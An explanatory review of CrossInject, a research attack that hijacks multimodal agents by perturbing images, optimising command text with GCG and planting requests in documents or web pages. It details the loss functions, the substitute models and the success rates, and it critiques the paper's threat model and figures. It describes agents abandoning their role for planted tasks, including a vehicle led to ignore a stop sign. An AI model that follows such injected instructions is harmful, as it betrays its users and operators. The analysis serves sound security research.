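# CrossInject: prompt injection through image and text together against multimodal agents

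## The agents under attack and what the attacker controls

CrossInject is a method for hijacking AI agents that read both images and text. Le Wang, Zonghao Ying and six colleagues posted it in April 2025 under the title *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* and presented it later that year at the ACM Multimedia conference. The attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels, inserts computed text into the command the agent receives, and plants a request in a document or web page the agent will read. The paper's central claim is that altering image and text together diverts an agent more often than altering either alone.

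### Models, agents and prompt injection

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models are usually built. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the image shows. A second component converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image and text as one sequence, with the image first, and writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, based on the whole sequence and the answer so far. Because the image and text are both numbers in the same sequence, changing the pixels can change the answer much as changing the wording can.

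A multimodal agent uses such a model to carry out a task. The model plans the steps, searches documents or the web, calls other software when needed, and then answers or acts. The developer sets the agent's role and limits in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply whatever the user types. One agent in the CrossInject experiments was a driving assistant whose system prompt was a single sentence telling it to follow the traffic rules strictly.

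Prompt injection is input that makes a model carry out an attacker's task instead of the intended one. It works because instruction-following models are poor at distinguishing instructions they should trust from text that arrived with the data. The model reads the system prompt, the user's request and a retrieved web page all as input, and an instruction hidden in the web page can look much like one in the system prompt.

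Security researchers classify prompt injections by where the attacker's instruction enters. In a direct injection, the person using the agent types it, while in an indirect injection it is in outside material that the agent processes. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), therefore identifies the attacker as the end user in the direct case and as whoever owns or supplies the outside material in the indirect one. Its example of a direct attack is a customer who persuades a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, retrieve confidential records from the company's internal data and perhaps send emails. In EchoLeak, a real case of indirect injection from mid-2025, a specially written email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by its user.

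### The agent as a formula

The CrossInject authors write an agent as a function *A* of four inputs, whose result *a* is the agent's answer or action:

*a* = *A*(*S*, *I*, *E*, *C*)

Under attack three of the four change, and the agent computes

*A*(*S*, *I* + *δ*, *E*′, *C*′)

where *δ* is the perturbation, the small change to the image's pixels. RecipeMaster, one of the authors' two main test agents, shows what each symbol stands for.

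| Input | RecipeMaster in normal use | RecipeMaster under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, the system prompt | The developer's instructions for a recipe assistant | The same, and hidden from the attacker |
| *I*, the image | A photo of ingredients | The same photo, with no pixel value moved by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| *E*, the external data | A document or web page that the agent consults | The same material with the attacker's request planted in it |
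| *C*, the user command | A request for a recipe | A command that carries text optimised by the attacker |

In normal use, someone uploads a photo of ingredients to RecipeMaster, asks what to cook, and gets a recipe. In an attack, the document RecipeMaster consults also contains a request to say whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. An agent that kept to its role would ignore this request. The attacker has computed the perturbation so that a vision model represents the photo as related to the planted task, and has computed the text in the command so that a language model becomes more likely to comply. If both work, RecipeMaster reports that the sentence is positive instead of giving a recipe.

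The request is in *E*′. The attack does not depend on a readable copy of it in the image or the command, which serve to make the agent more likely to act on the request in the document. *S* remains unchanged, and the attacker has to overcome its instructions without having seen them.

### The test agents and their injected tasks

The second main test agent, PoetryGenius, writes metrical verse from landscape photos and the user's stated preferences. Both agents consult local documents and online material and take several steps, including calls to other software, before they answer. Each agent has two versions, one running on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and one on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, which makes four agents in all. Both models' weights are public, but the attack does not use them. It is computed on other open models that stand in for the target.

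CrossInject draws the attacker's tasks from three public datasets, using 100 random items from each: CoEDIT for text editing, SST2 for sentiment analysis, and Code-to-Text for explaining code. It places the instructions directly in the text of local documents or among HTML tags and stray whitespace on web pages, roughly as they would appear in the raw source of a real page, where the agent has to pick them out.

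Another language model, Qwen-Max, judged the results. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, averaged over three runs of each experiment. A naive baseline gave the agent the attacker's request plainly, with no optimised image or text. Qwen-Max also scored the agents' ordinary work with no attack under way, and all four scored 100%. This rules out the explanation that the agents stray from their tasks anyway, but it also suggests that the ordinary requests were easy.

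None of the three injected tasks does any harm beyond the loss of the recipe. Correcting a sentence or labelling its tone counts as a hijack because it is outside a recipe assistant's role. A later study from UC Berkeley and Meta, *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), counts an attack as successful only when the agent reveals private information or issues a tool call (a command to another program) with the attacker's exact function name and arguments, where one spelling mistake can make the call fail. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), another later study, attacks computer-using agents with goals that include copying the user's private login key and shutting down a VPN service.

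The gap limits what one can conclude from the CrossInject results. Safety training gives a model some reason to refuse an instruction on a web page to reveal a private key, but hardly any reason to refuse an instruction to judge whether a film review is favourable. The main experiments therefore measure how easily an agent leaves its role, but not whether the same agent would follow a dangerous instruction. The driving assistant test comes closer to measuring that, since the injected command was for a small commercial vehicle to accelerate along a road where a stop sign and the system prompt required it to turn off, but it covered only one scenario on a model track.

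### Who the attacker is

CrossInject's threat model assumes an attacker with limited knowledge of the agent. The attacker has black-box access, so they can send inputs and see outputs but can't inspect the model's weights or gradients (which show how to adjust an input for a desired effect). They also don't know the system prompt, only a description of the agent's role, such as making recipes from photos.

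The threat model generously lets the attacker set the image, the external data and the user's own command, which is everything in the formula except *S*.

The user plainly has all of that. A user of a public recipe assistant chooses which photo to upload, types the command, and can attach a document or point the agent to a web page. On this reading, CrossInject is a way for users to attack a service, and it harms the operator by breaking its limits on the agent. The vehicle experiment fits this reading best. The vehicle had no channel for outside documents, so CrossInject gave it the malicious task as a user command and confined the image attack to a patch on the stop sign.

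This reading is awkward, though, because a user who can type anything into the command box has no obvious need to hide the request in a web page first. They might have a reason in some systems, for instance if the operator screens commands more strictly than retrieved documents, but the set-up looks more natural if the attacker is someone other than the user.

Suppose the attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim. The attacker can easily supply two of the three inputs by putting up a web page with a planted instruction and an altered picture, then waiting for someone's agent to read the instruction and for its user to upload the picture. The third input, the user's command, is harder to control. The victim would have to send the agent text that the attacker had optimised, which could happen if she pasted in a ready-made prompt from a website or if a program between her and the agent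 rewrote what she typed. Both are plausible, but each is an extra condition, and she might well notice, because this kind of optimisation often produces gibberish, as Chhabra and colleagues point out. An attacker who can already edit her command could also put the request straight into it and skip the web page. In the CrossInject paper's tests, the attack succeeded less often without the optimised text, a setup closer to what a stranger could manage.

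Most of the later work on injection through images draws the line exactly here, and keeps the attacker away from the user's words:

- *ARGUS* (2025), a defence by Weikai Lu, Ziqian Zeng and colleagues, assumes an attacker who knows what any regular user knows and can tamper only with the external data.
- In *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), also about a defence, the attacker can write into an image, video or sound recording but has no access to the user's instruction.
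- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileInject*, who test agents that operate a phone, trust whatever comes from the developer and the user and distrust everything the agent observes while it works.
- The attacker in *AgentHijack* controls one visible region of a web page. A user asks for help with installing a program, the agent opens a page to find out how, and the picture on the page induces it to run a different command. Liu and colleagues do let this attacker compute the picture on the very model under attack, so theirs knows more than CrossInject's and touches much less.

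Chen and colleagues list four requirements for a practical attack through images, and they mark CrossInject as failing one of them, that the attacker changes only the image. They credit it with meeting another, that the user's request is realistic, which by their definition means the attacker must not have chosen it. That seems lenient, since the attacker in CrossInject writes part of the command, though the agents in these experiments do have a real job to be diverted from.

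Which protections can help depends on who is attacking whom. If the user is honest, a developer can try to build an agent that takes orders only from the user and treats everything in pictures and documents as information. That rule doesn't protect against a dishonest user, whose text arrives through the channel the agent has learned to trust, so the operator has to limit what the agent will do for anyone. Who is attacking whom also affects how alarming a success rate is. An attacker who controls only the image has to override a genuine request from the user, and Chen and colleagues found that current models often don't let words in a picture do that. CrossInject's success rates come from an attacker who can also influence the command, so they should not be taken as the odds that a stranger's picture will hijack someone's assistant.

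### The dispute over "cross-modal"

CrossInject calls its attack cross-modal because it works across two kinds of input, or modalities, at once. In May 2026 Yang and colleagues proposed a narrower use of the word. They call an attack "multimodal" if it alters both text and image but only the altered text changes the model's task, while the altered image adds evidence for the answer the attacker wants. They keep "cross-modal" for attacks that leave the user's text unchanged and alter the image so that the model takes the same words to mean a different task. In one of their experiments, the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, and the attacker alters the image to try to make the model respond as if the user had asked which animal the picture shows.

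By that definition CrossInject is multimodal, and Yang and colleagues class it with the attacks that change both inputs. That is fair as far as the user's command is concerned. However, their formula has only one text input, which doesn't separate the command from documents the agent retrieves, so an instruction planted in a document counts as altered text even if the command is untouched. A version of CrossInject that a stranger could carry out, with a doctored image and a doctored web page, would still count as multimodal.

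*MobileInject*, by Wang and colleagues, uses "cross-modal injection" in a third sense. A phone agent typically receives each screen as both a screenshot and a written description of its buttons and text, and the term here means that the same malicious instruction appears in both.

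## How the image and the text command are made

The attacker computes the altered image and the text command separately, on different open models. Wang, Ying and colleagues call the image computation Visual Latent Alignment and the text computation Textual Guidance Enhancement. The two computations share only the planted instruction they start from.

### Turning an instruction into a perturbation

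To make the image, the attacker first rewrites the planted instruction as a description of someone carrying out the task in a particular place. For example, an instruction to improve a piece of writing becomes a description of a person working on a text in a bare room. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion then generates an image from the description.

The attacker uses this drawing only as a target, and the agent never receives it. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the real photo (of ingredients, in RecipeMaster's case) until several vision encoders give it a feature vector close to the drawing's. Such a drawing can convey what a task is about but not the exact request, since a person bent over a page could be editing it, judging its tone or just reading it.

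The attacker measures progress with a loss, a number to make as small as possible:

*L*ᵥ(*δ*) = ¼ Σₖ ‖ *u*ₖ(*I* + *δ*) − *u*ₖ(*I*ₜ) ‖₂, with no pixel value changed by more than 16

Here *I* + *δ* is the altered photo, *I*ₜ is the drawing, and *u*ₖ is the feature vector from encoder number *k*, rescaled to length 1 so that an encoder with large numbers doesn't dominate the average. The double bars with a small 2 stand for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The paper's text calls it an ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest single difference between two lists of numbers. That term fits the limit on the pixels but not the distance between feature vectors.

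For vectors of length 1, the distance depends only on the angle between them:

distance = √(2 − 2 cos *θ*)

The cosine, usually called cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the photo and the drawing start with a similarity of 0.2, which puts them √1.6 ≈ 1.26 apart. If the perturbation raises the similarity to 0.8, the distance halves to √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

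The average runs over four open encoders, three CLIP models and SigLIP, because a perturbation computed on a single encoder tends to exploit that encoder's quirks. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) report that a newer attack of the same family succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 44.5% of attempts when it used three encoders and 6% when it used one.

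CrossInject minimises the loss in 200 steps with SSA-CWA, an algorithm from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The algorithm varies the image's frequency content during the computation and favours perturbations that keep working under small changes, both of which should help on unfamiliar models. Matching a target picture across several encoders, with a budget of 16, was still standard in 2026, but SSA-CWA did poorly in a later test. Yuan and colleagues used it as a baseline on six closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and it failed on all 100 image pairs with every model. Their own method succeeded in 44.5% to 76.8% of attempts.

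Their test was stricter than CrossInject's requirement, since the model had to describe the altered photo much as it would describe the target picture. CrossInject only needs the photo to make the agent more likely to follow an instruction it can already read. Still, most newer attacks go beyond CrossInject's comparison of one vector for the whole image and also match features of small patches. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attributes poor transfer to the whole-image comparison.

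### Why the target is a picture

An obvious shortcut is to skip the drawing and push the photo's feature vector toward the instruction's. CLIP seems well suited to this because OpenAI trained its image and text encoders together so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors.

In practice, image and text vectors stay apart, a separation called the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed CLIP's vectors for 5,000 captioned photos and found that images and texts occupied separate regions, whose centres were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers attributed the gap partly to the encoders' different random starting points, a difference that training did not remove.

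A newer explanation attributes more of the modality gap to the training itself. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on pictures of handwritten digits. With CLIP's training loss and settings similar to CLIP's, a gap still opened almost immediately. The loss compares matched pairs with mismatched ones, and the encoders can lower it by moving their two groups of outputs apart as well as by drawing matched pairs together.

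Wang, Ying and colleagues aim at a picture because, they say, the gap makes it difficult to align an image directly with text. They took the idea of a generated target from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), whose measurements suggest a somewhat different reason. On one version of CLIP, an unrelated photo had a similarity of 0.142 to the target text, a picture generated from that text had 0.313, and a photo perturbed toward the text reached 0.570. Direct alignment with text was therefore easy on the model used to compute the perturbation, and it brought the photo closer to the text than the generated picture was.

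Zhao and colleagues gave both kinds of altered photo to six other vision-language models and compared the answers with the target text. Aiming at a picture worked better on all six, by a wide margin on BLIP (0.755 against 0.483) and by almost nothing on LLaVA (0.400 against 0.397). They suspected that the perturbation aimed at text was overfitted to the substitute model. That seems right. Other encoders can also process a target picture, but a photo whose vector is much nearer to a text than any real picture's would be is probably in a region that real pictures never reach, and a different encoder has no particular reason to put it in the corresponding place.

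In CrossInject's own comparison, a picture also worked better than text as the target. On the sentiment task with local documents, the full attack succeeded 90.3% of the time with a picture and 79.2% with text, averaged over the four agent-model pairs. Aiming at text still worked better than leaving the photo unchanged for RecipeMaster, by 18 points on Qwen2-VL and 10.7 on Phi-3.5-vision, but it made almost no difference for PoetryGenius.

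### Searching for the command

To create the text command, the attacker first needs a stand-in for the system prompt. CrossInject gives GPT-4 a description of the agent's role and has it write a plausible system prompt, *S*′, on the assumption that the developer has added strong defences. It assumes strong defences because a command that overcomes them should also overcome weaker ones in the real prompt. On average, *S*′ served as well as the real system prompts did.

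The attacker then looks for a command *C*′ that minimises a second loss:

*L*ₜ(*C*′) = −log *p*(*T* | *S*′, *d*, *C*′)

*T* is the opening of a compliant reply, and *d* is the planted instruction. *p*(*T* | *S*′, *d*, *C*′) is the probability that a substitute language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, begins its answer with *T* after reading the guessed system prompt, the instruction and the command. The loss gets smaller as this probability rises.

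A language model produces text in fragments called tokens, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. If an opening has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, the whole opening has a probability of about 1% and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 4.6. If a better command raises each token's probability to 0.9, the opening's probability rises to 59% and the loss drops to 0.5.

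Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed the loss and the search method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to get harmful answers out of safety-trained chatbots. They targeted the opening of the model's answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and targeting one exact answer would exclude the others. A model that has begun to comply also usually continues. Targeting only the first token would be too loose, since a string could produce an agreeable first word by changing the subject, so their target opening also restated the request.

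Finding the command is harder than perturbing the photo. An attacker can raise a pixel value slightly and check whether the loss improves, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. Testing every replacement is impractical because a command of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 would give two million single-token swaps at every step. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements at each position are likely to lower the loss. It then runs the model on a random batch of these candidates to measure the true loss for each, keeps the best and repeats the process.

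CrossInject starts from a random string and runs 100 rounds, each with 256 candidates per position and a batch of 512. GCG checks the candidates before choosing one because the gradients are only a rough guide. It also considers every position in each round, whereas an earlier method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance. Zou and colleagues found that this made a surprisingly large difference. In their test, GCG got the open model Vicuna to produce the exact target text for 88 of 100 harmful strings, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt.

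A model that begins by complying may still not complete the task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked a small Qwen model with GCG and measured a 93.3% success rate when they checked only for stock refusal phrases, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answer was actually harmful. CrossInject avoids this error because its judge assessed whether the agent had carried out the injected task. Tan and colleagues also found that GCG succeeded only 4% of the time on the larger, 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, though they used harmful requests, which a model is more likely to refuse.

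The command also has to work in conditions that the search did not cover. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not take images, so the search leaves out the photo. It also leaves out the document or web page around the planted instruction, because that material varies between uses. The loss has no separate term for an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe. The paper's introduction describes the optimised text as an addition to the user's prompt, but the search does not test whether the text would override a genuine request there.

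Strings made with GCG sometimes work on new prompts and models. To find out when, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, computed 10,000 strings on each of four models. The best predictor was how far a string shifted the model's internal state away from a direction associated with refusal. Similarity of meaning between the old and new prompts mattered little. Strings also transferred better from a more resistant model to a less resistant one than the reverse, which gives some support for assuming a strict system prompt. But the study covered refusals of harmful requests. A recipe assistant that declines to label a sentence is keeping to its role, and that behavior may depend on something else inside the model.

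### What each part adds

The CrossInject authors removed one part at a time on the sentiment task with local documents. Together with the naive baseline from their main experiment, this gives four conditions to compare:

| Agent and model | Naive baseline | Image part only | Command only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecipeMaster, Qwen2-VL | 25.3% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 97.0% |
| RecipeMaster, Phi-3.5-vision | 76.3% | 81.0% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
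| PoetryGenius, Qwen2-VL | 43.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| PoetryGenius, Phi-3.5-vision | 52.0% | 76.0% | 67.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean | 49.2% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 90.3% |

On average, the image part adds about 22 percentage points to the baseline success rate, and the command adds about 23. If the two gains added up, the full attack would succeed 94% of the time, slightly more than it did. Both parts are clearly useful, but these averages give no clear sign that combining them has an extra effect.

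Success rates can't exceed 100%, which complicates the comparison. For PoetryGenius on Qwen2-VL, each part alone adds 35 points, so adding both gains to the baseline would give an impossible 113%. Comparing failure rates is one way around this. The image part alone cuts the failure rate from 51% to 29%, and the command alone cuts it to 28%. If each removed the same share of failures whether or not the other was present, 16% of attempts would still fail with both. The actual figure was 10%, so by this measure the combination works slightly better than the separate effects would predict. RecipeMaster on Phi-3.5-vision also hints at an interaction, since the command alone did slightly worse than the baseline but added nine points once the image part was in place. Four agent-model pairs are too few to settle whether the parts interact.

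The design gives no strong reason to expect a large interaction between the image and the text either. The paper describes the attack as carefully coordinated across the two, but the loss for each doesn't include the other's output. They are coordinated in the sense that both point to the same instruction.

The paper's text reports larger effects than its tables do. The average loss from removing the command is 24.8 points in the text but 19.0 in the table. For removing the image part, it is 18.7 in the text and 18.4 in the table. Both figures in the text match the result of pooling the trials that removed a part with those that replaced it with a random substitute, which is probably how the discrepancy arose.

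Replacing the computed perturbation with random noise of the same budget left the average success rate at 71.3%, about the same as with an untouched photo. Stronger computed perturbations worked better. Raising the budget from 2 to 32 increased success from roughly 70% to 90%, with little further gain after 16.

Replacing the computed command with a random string worked worse than using no command in three of the four cases, and lowered the average success rate from 71.3% to 59.8%. The authors suggest that nonsense distracts the agent from the planted instruction. The exception was RecipeMaster on Qwen2-VL, where a random string raised the success rate from 50% to 62.3%. Some of the command's large effect on that agent may therefore come from adding any odd text, rather than from the search.

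Removing parts of an attack isn't enough to test for a true cross-modal effect. In *MobileInject*, Wang and colleagues compared injections through the screenshot or the text description alone with injections through both. They kept the number of times the agent encountered the instruction equal, so that repetition couldn't explain any difference, and using both channels still worked best. CrossInject has no such control, and its image contains no readable instruction, so the *MobileInject* result doesn't directly apply to it.

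The CrossInject experiments also don't show why the perturbed photo helps. CrossInject attributes the effect to the agent's model linking the photo to the injected task. But RecipeMaster also has less reason to write a recipe if the model no longer recognises ingredients in the photo, whatever it sees instead. Testing with random noise can't distinguish the two explanations, because the noise probably leaves the ingredients recognisable. Perturbing the photo so that the model sees it as a drawing of some unrelated scene could distinguish them, but the experiments did not include this test.

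## How often the attack works and how far it transfers

Wang and colleagues tested CrossInject in 16 settings: two agents, each on two models, with two injected tasks and two places to plant the attacker's request. Results for a third task, explaining code, are in the paper's supplement. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Plain" is the naive baseline, and UPI is an earlier text-only attack that adds an optimised string to the request.

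| Agent and model | Documents: plain | Documents: UPI | Documents: CrossInject | Web pages: plain | Web pages: UPI | Web pages: CrossInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sentiment analysis* | | | | | | |
| RecipeMaster, Qwen2-VL | 25.3 | 29.3 | 97.0 | 30.0 | 15.3 | 61.0 |
| RecipeMaster, Phi-3.5-vision | 76.3 | 17.3 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| PoetryGenius, Qwen2-VL | 43.0 | 60.3 | 84.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 | 80.7 |
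| PoetryGenius, Phi-3.5-vision | 52.0 | 4.3 | 90.0 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| *Text editing* | | | | | | |
| RecipeMaster, Qwen2-VL | 21.0 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 17.3 | 39.0 |
| RecipeMaster, Phi-3.5-vision | 57.3 | 16.0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 1.7 | 64.3 |
| PoetryGenius, Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| PoetryGenius, Phi-3.5-vision | 41.0 | 27.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
| Mean | 41.9 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 38.9 | 20.8 | 56.3 |

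CrossInject had the highest success rate in every setting and averaged 61.7%. Even without it, the agents carried out an attacker's plainly stated request 40.4% of the time, so the optimised image and text together add about 21 percentage points.

Most of that gain comes from sentiment analysis, where CrossInject beat the plain request by an average of 41.1 points with documents and 24.6 with web pages. For text editing, the average gains were 9.3 and 10.3 points, and some individual gains were tiny. With web pages, PoetryGenius on Qwen2-VL edited the attacker's text 8.3% of the time under CrossInject and 5.3% under the plain request. With 100 requests per task, a three-point gap could easily be chance. However, all eight text-editing comparisons favour CrossInject, so the small average gain is probably real.

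The paper doesn't explain why the two tasks differ so much. Labelling a sentence takes one word, whereas editing takes a longer answer, which may be part of the reason. Tuning may also have contributed, because the authors chose a perturbation budget of 16 and 100 rounds of text search after trying alternatives on sentiment analysis with local documents, the combination in which the attack does best. They also tested substitute models, system prompts and defences on that combination, so those results start from a success rate of about 90%, which the attack doesn't reach elsewhere.

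CrossInject's success rate fell by about 11 points on average when the request was moved from a document to a web page. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of picking an instruction out of raw page source. That explanation fits text editing, where the plain request also did worse on web pages. It fits sentiment analysis poorly, because the plain request did slightly better on web pages (50.6% against 49.2%) while CrossInject fell from 90.3% to 75.2%. Another possible reason is that the attacker computes the text command against the bare instruction, so a cluttered page is further from the conditions the command was made for.

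### The comparison with earlier attacks

UPI's success rate averaged 22.5%, well below that of the plain request, which makes it a weak baseline. It beat the plain request in only six of the 16 settings, by an average of 5.4 points, and in one setting it cut an agent's compliance from 64.3% to zero. The authors conclude from UPI's failure that changing the text alone is not enough to hijack a multimodal agent. But their own optimised command, used without the altered image, succeeded 71.9% of the time on sentiment analysis with documents, compared with 27.8% for UPI. The problem seems to lie more with UPI, or with how it carried over to these agents, than with text-only attacks in general.

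The other rival, JIP, which hides the attacker's instruction in the features of an image, scored 0% throughout. The authors take this as evidence that images alone cannot carry a prompt injection into current agents. The result does suggest that the models could not recover an instruction from image features alone. But agents that could read the request in plain text followed it 40.4% of the time, so a score of exactly zero implies that the JIP trials contained no readable copy of it. CrossInject always includes one, in the document or web page, so the gap between the two attacks mostly reflects whether the agent could read the request.

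### Where the headline figure comes from

The preprint's abstract says that CrossInject raises attack success rates by "at least" 26.4%. That number matches the mean of two web-page gains, 17.4 points over the plain request and 35.5 over UPI, so "at least" is wrong. The smaller gain is the one that shows how much the optimisation helps an attacker who could otherwise just ask. The paper also gives maximum gains of 71.7 points for documents and 34.0 for web pages, both over the plain request alone.

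Another version of the abstract, in Paper Digest's *Most Influential ACM MULTIMEDIA 2025 Paper* (2026), gives a minimum gain of 30.1%. The results table did not change between the second and fourth versions of the preprint, and its gains over the plain request and UPI average 30.3 across all 16 settings. The conference version may have used different baselines, which would change the average gain even if CrossInject's own results stayed the same. *面向LLM Agent的提示注入攻击* (袁, 2026), a Chinese seminar talk that cites the conference version, lists a text-only attack called FB where the preprint has UPI.

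### Does the text command carry over?

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of substitute language model matters by repeating the command search on three models older than Llama-3.1. The next table shows results averaged over the two agents that run on each target model, including results with no command and with a random string. Every test used the altered image.

| Where the command came from | Agents on Qwen2-VL | Agents on Phi-3.5-vision | All four |
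|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 64.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Random string | 65.7% | 53.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.5% | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.5% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (CrossInject's choice) | 90.5% | 90.0% | 90.3% |

Averaged over all four agents, commands from Llama-2 and Vicuna were no better than leaving the command out, but the results differed sharply between the two target models. On Qwen2-VL, commands from any of the four substitute models helped, and one from Llama-2 raised the success rate on PoetryGenius to 99%, the highest in any of these tests. On Phi-3.5-vision, commands from the three older models made the attack less successful, and Llama-2's did about as badly as random characters. Only Llama-3.1 produced commands that worked on both.

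An attacker with black-box access could discover this by trying commands from several substitutes on the target, but an attacker with only one attempt could not, and might do better without an optimised command. With only two agents per target model, the split could also be partly due to chance in the search.

The CrossInject paper gives two explanations for Llama-3.1's advantage. The first is that it had more and better training data than Llama-2, which is plausible but hard to test with four models. The second is that a substitute works better if its architecture resembles the target's. The paper describes Mistral-7B as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and contrasts it with Llama-3.1 and the target models, which are dense (they use all of them). But Mistral-7B is also dense; the same company's mixture-of-experts model is Mixtral. The second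 explanation also doesn't fit well with the results for Llama-2 and Vicuna, which are dense too but did worse than Mistral on average.

Running the search for longer did not reliably help either. In tests of five lengths between 50 and 150 rounds, success rose until about 100 rounds and then levelled off for RecipeMaster on Qwen2-VL and PoetryGenius on Phi-3.5-vision. For the other two pairs, it only fluctuated. Fitting the command more closely to the substitute evidently does not always make it work better on the target.

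Not knowing the system prompt, by contrast, did not lower the attack's average success rate, which was 90.3% whether the commands were computed against the agents' real system prompts or against GPT-4's guesses. The paper reports a 3.0-point advantage for the real prompts, but this figure covers only the three cases in which they helped. In the fourth, RecipeMaster on Qwen2-VL, the real prompt did nine points worse than the guess. Keeping the system prompt secret would therefore have given these agents little protection. However, they are simple agents with easily described roles, and GPT-4 might guess less well at a long commercial prompt full of product-specific rules.

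### Does the image carry over?

The altered photo has to work on a vision encoder that the attacker can't access. This is harder the less that encoder resembles the four substitutes. The authors chose those four partly because many multimodal systems use them, so a target is more likely to contain one of them or a close relative. Their experiments do not separate targets with a related encoder from targets without one, so the results can't show how well the attack would work on an unrelated encoder.

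Increasing the size of the perturbation raises the success rate only up to a point. With a budget of 2, the full attack succeeded about as often as with an untouched photo, so a change that small probably had no effect. At 32, success against RecipeMaster on Qwen2-VL fell slightly, which the authors tentatively attribute to the perturbation fitting the substitute encoders too closely.

Yang and colleagues tested CrossInject's image part more broadly, as a baseline for their own attack. They ran it on six other vision-language models: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, BLIVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to one of CrossInject's targets. They aimed the perturbation at a photo of a sheep, a cat or a phone. An attempt succeeded if the model did the attacker's task of naming an animal or object instead of answering the user's question.

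The image part of the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time on average, but it evidently transferred much better to some models than to others. It worked in 71% to 95% of attempts on BLIP-2, depending on the image collection, and in 12% to 17% on the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4. On Qwen2.5-VL the rate ranged from 6% to 56%, so success on a single model can also depend heavily on which pictures the attacker uses.

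The decimal places make these figures look more reliable than they are. An appendix to the paper gives different results for the same baseline, averaging 54.6%, and the paper's text quotes that higher average. The two sets of results should match, because the baseline attack does not depend on the source model that the researchers varied. The sample also looks smaller than the 500 images per collection that the paper describes. All six main-table rates for one collection, ImageNet, are exact multiples of 1/55, and several are impossible with 500 images.

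The task was also quite different from CrossInject's. It had no agent, planted document or optimised command, so the picture alone had to change the model's behaviour. The 40.7% rate in this harder test is therefore weak evidence of how often the complete attack would work on these models.

The rerun also raises doubts about stealth. Wang and colleagues say the altered image is visually indistinguishable from the original. Yang and colleagues, using the same per-pixel budget of 16, found visible traces of the target, with sheep-like patterns in one set of images and cat-like and phone-like patterns in the others. On LPIPS, a standard measure of perceived difference where lower is better, CrossInject's image part scored 56 to 78 and their own attack scored 18 to 21. Yang and colleagues had an interest in making a baseline look bad, and a close-up of one animal may leave a more recognisable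 imprint than a drawing of someone working in a room. Still, limiting how much each pixel can change evidently doesn't guarantee that nobody will notice the result.

### Closed commercial models

CrossInject's threat model gives ChatGPT and Grok as examples of services that an attacker can reach only from outside, but the main experiments used much weaker targets. Yuan and colleagues give the size of the Qwen2-VL version as two billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-vision is also a small model. Success on these models does not show that the attack would work on a leading commercial model. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because CrossInject's image algorithm, SSA-CWA, failed when Yuan and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

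Other image attacks do succeed. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make four closed models produce a sentence the attacker chose. Their attack overlays the sentence faintly on a photo and adds a computed perturbation, keeping the combined change within a budget of 16. The perturbation moves the photo's features towards those of both the sentence and an image of the written sentence. Unlike CrossInject's drawings, an image of text can state a request in words.

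| Model | Describing a photo | Answering a question about an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude-4.5 | 7% | 2% |

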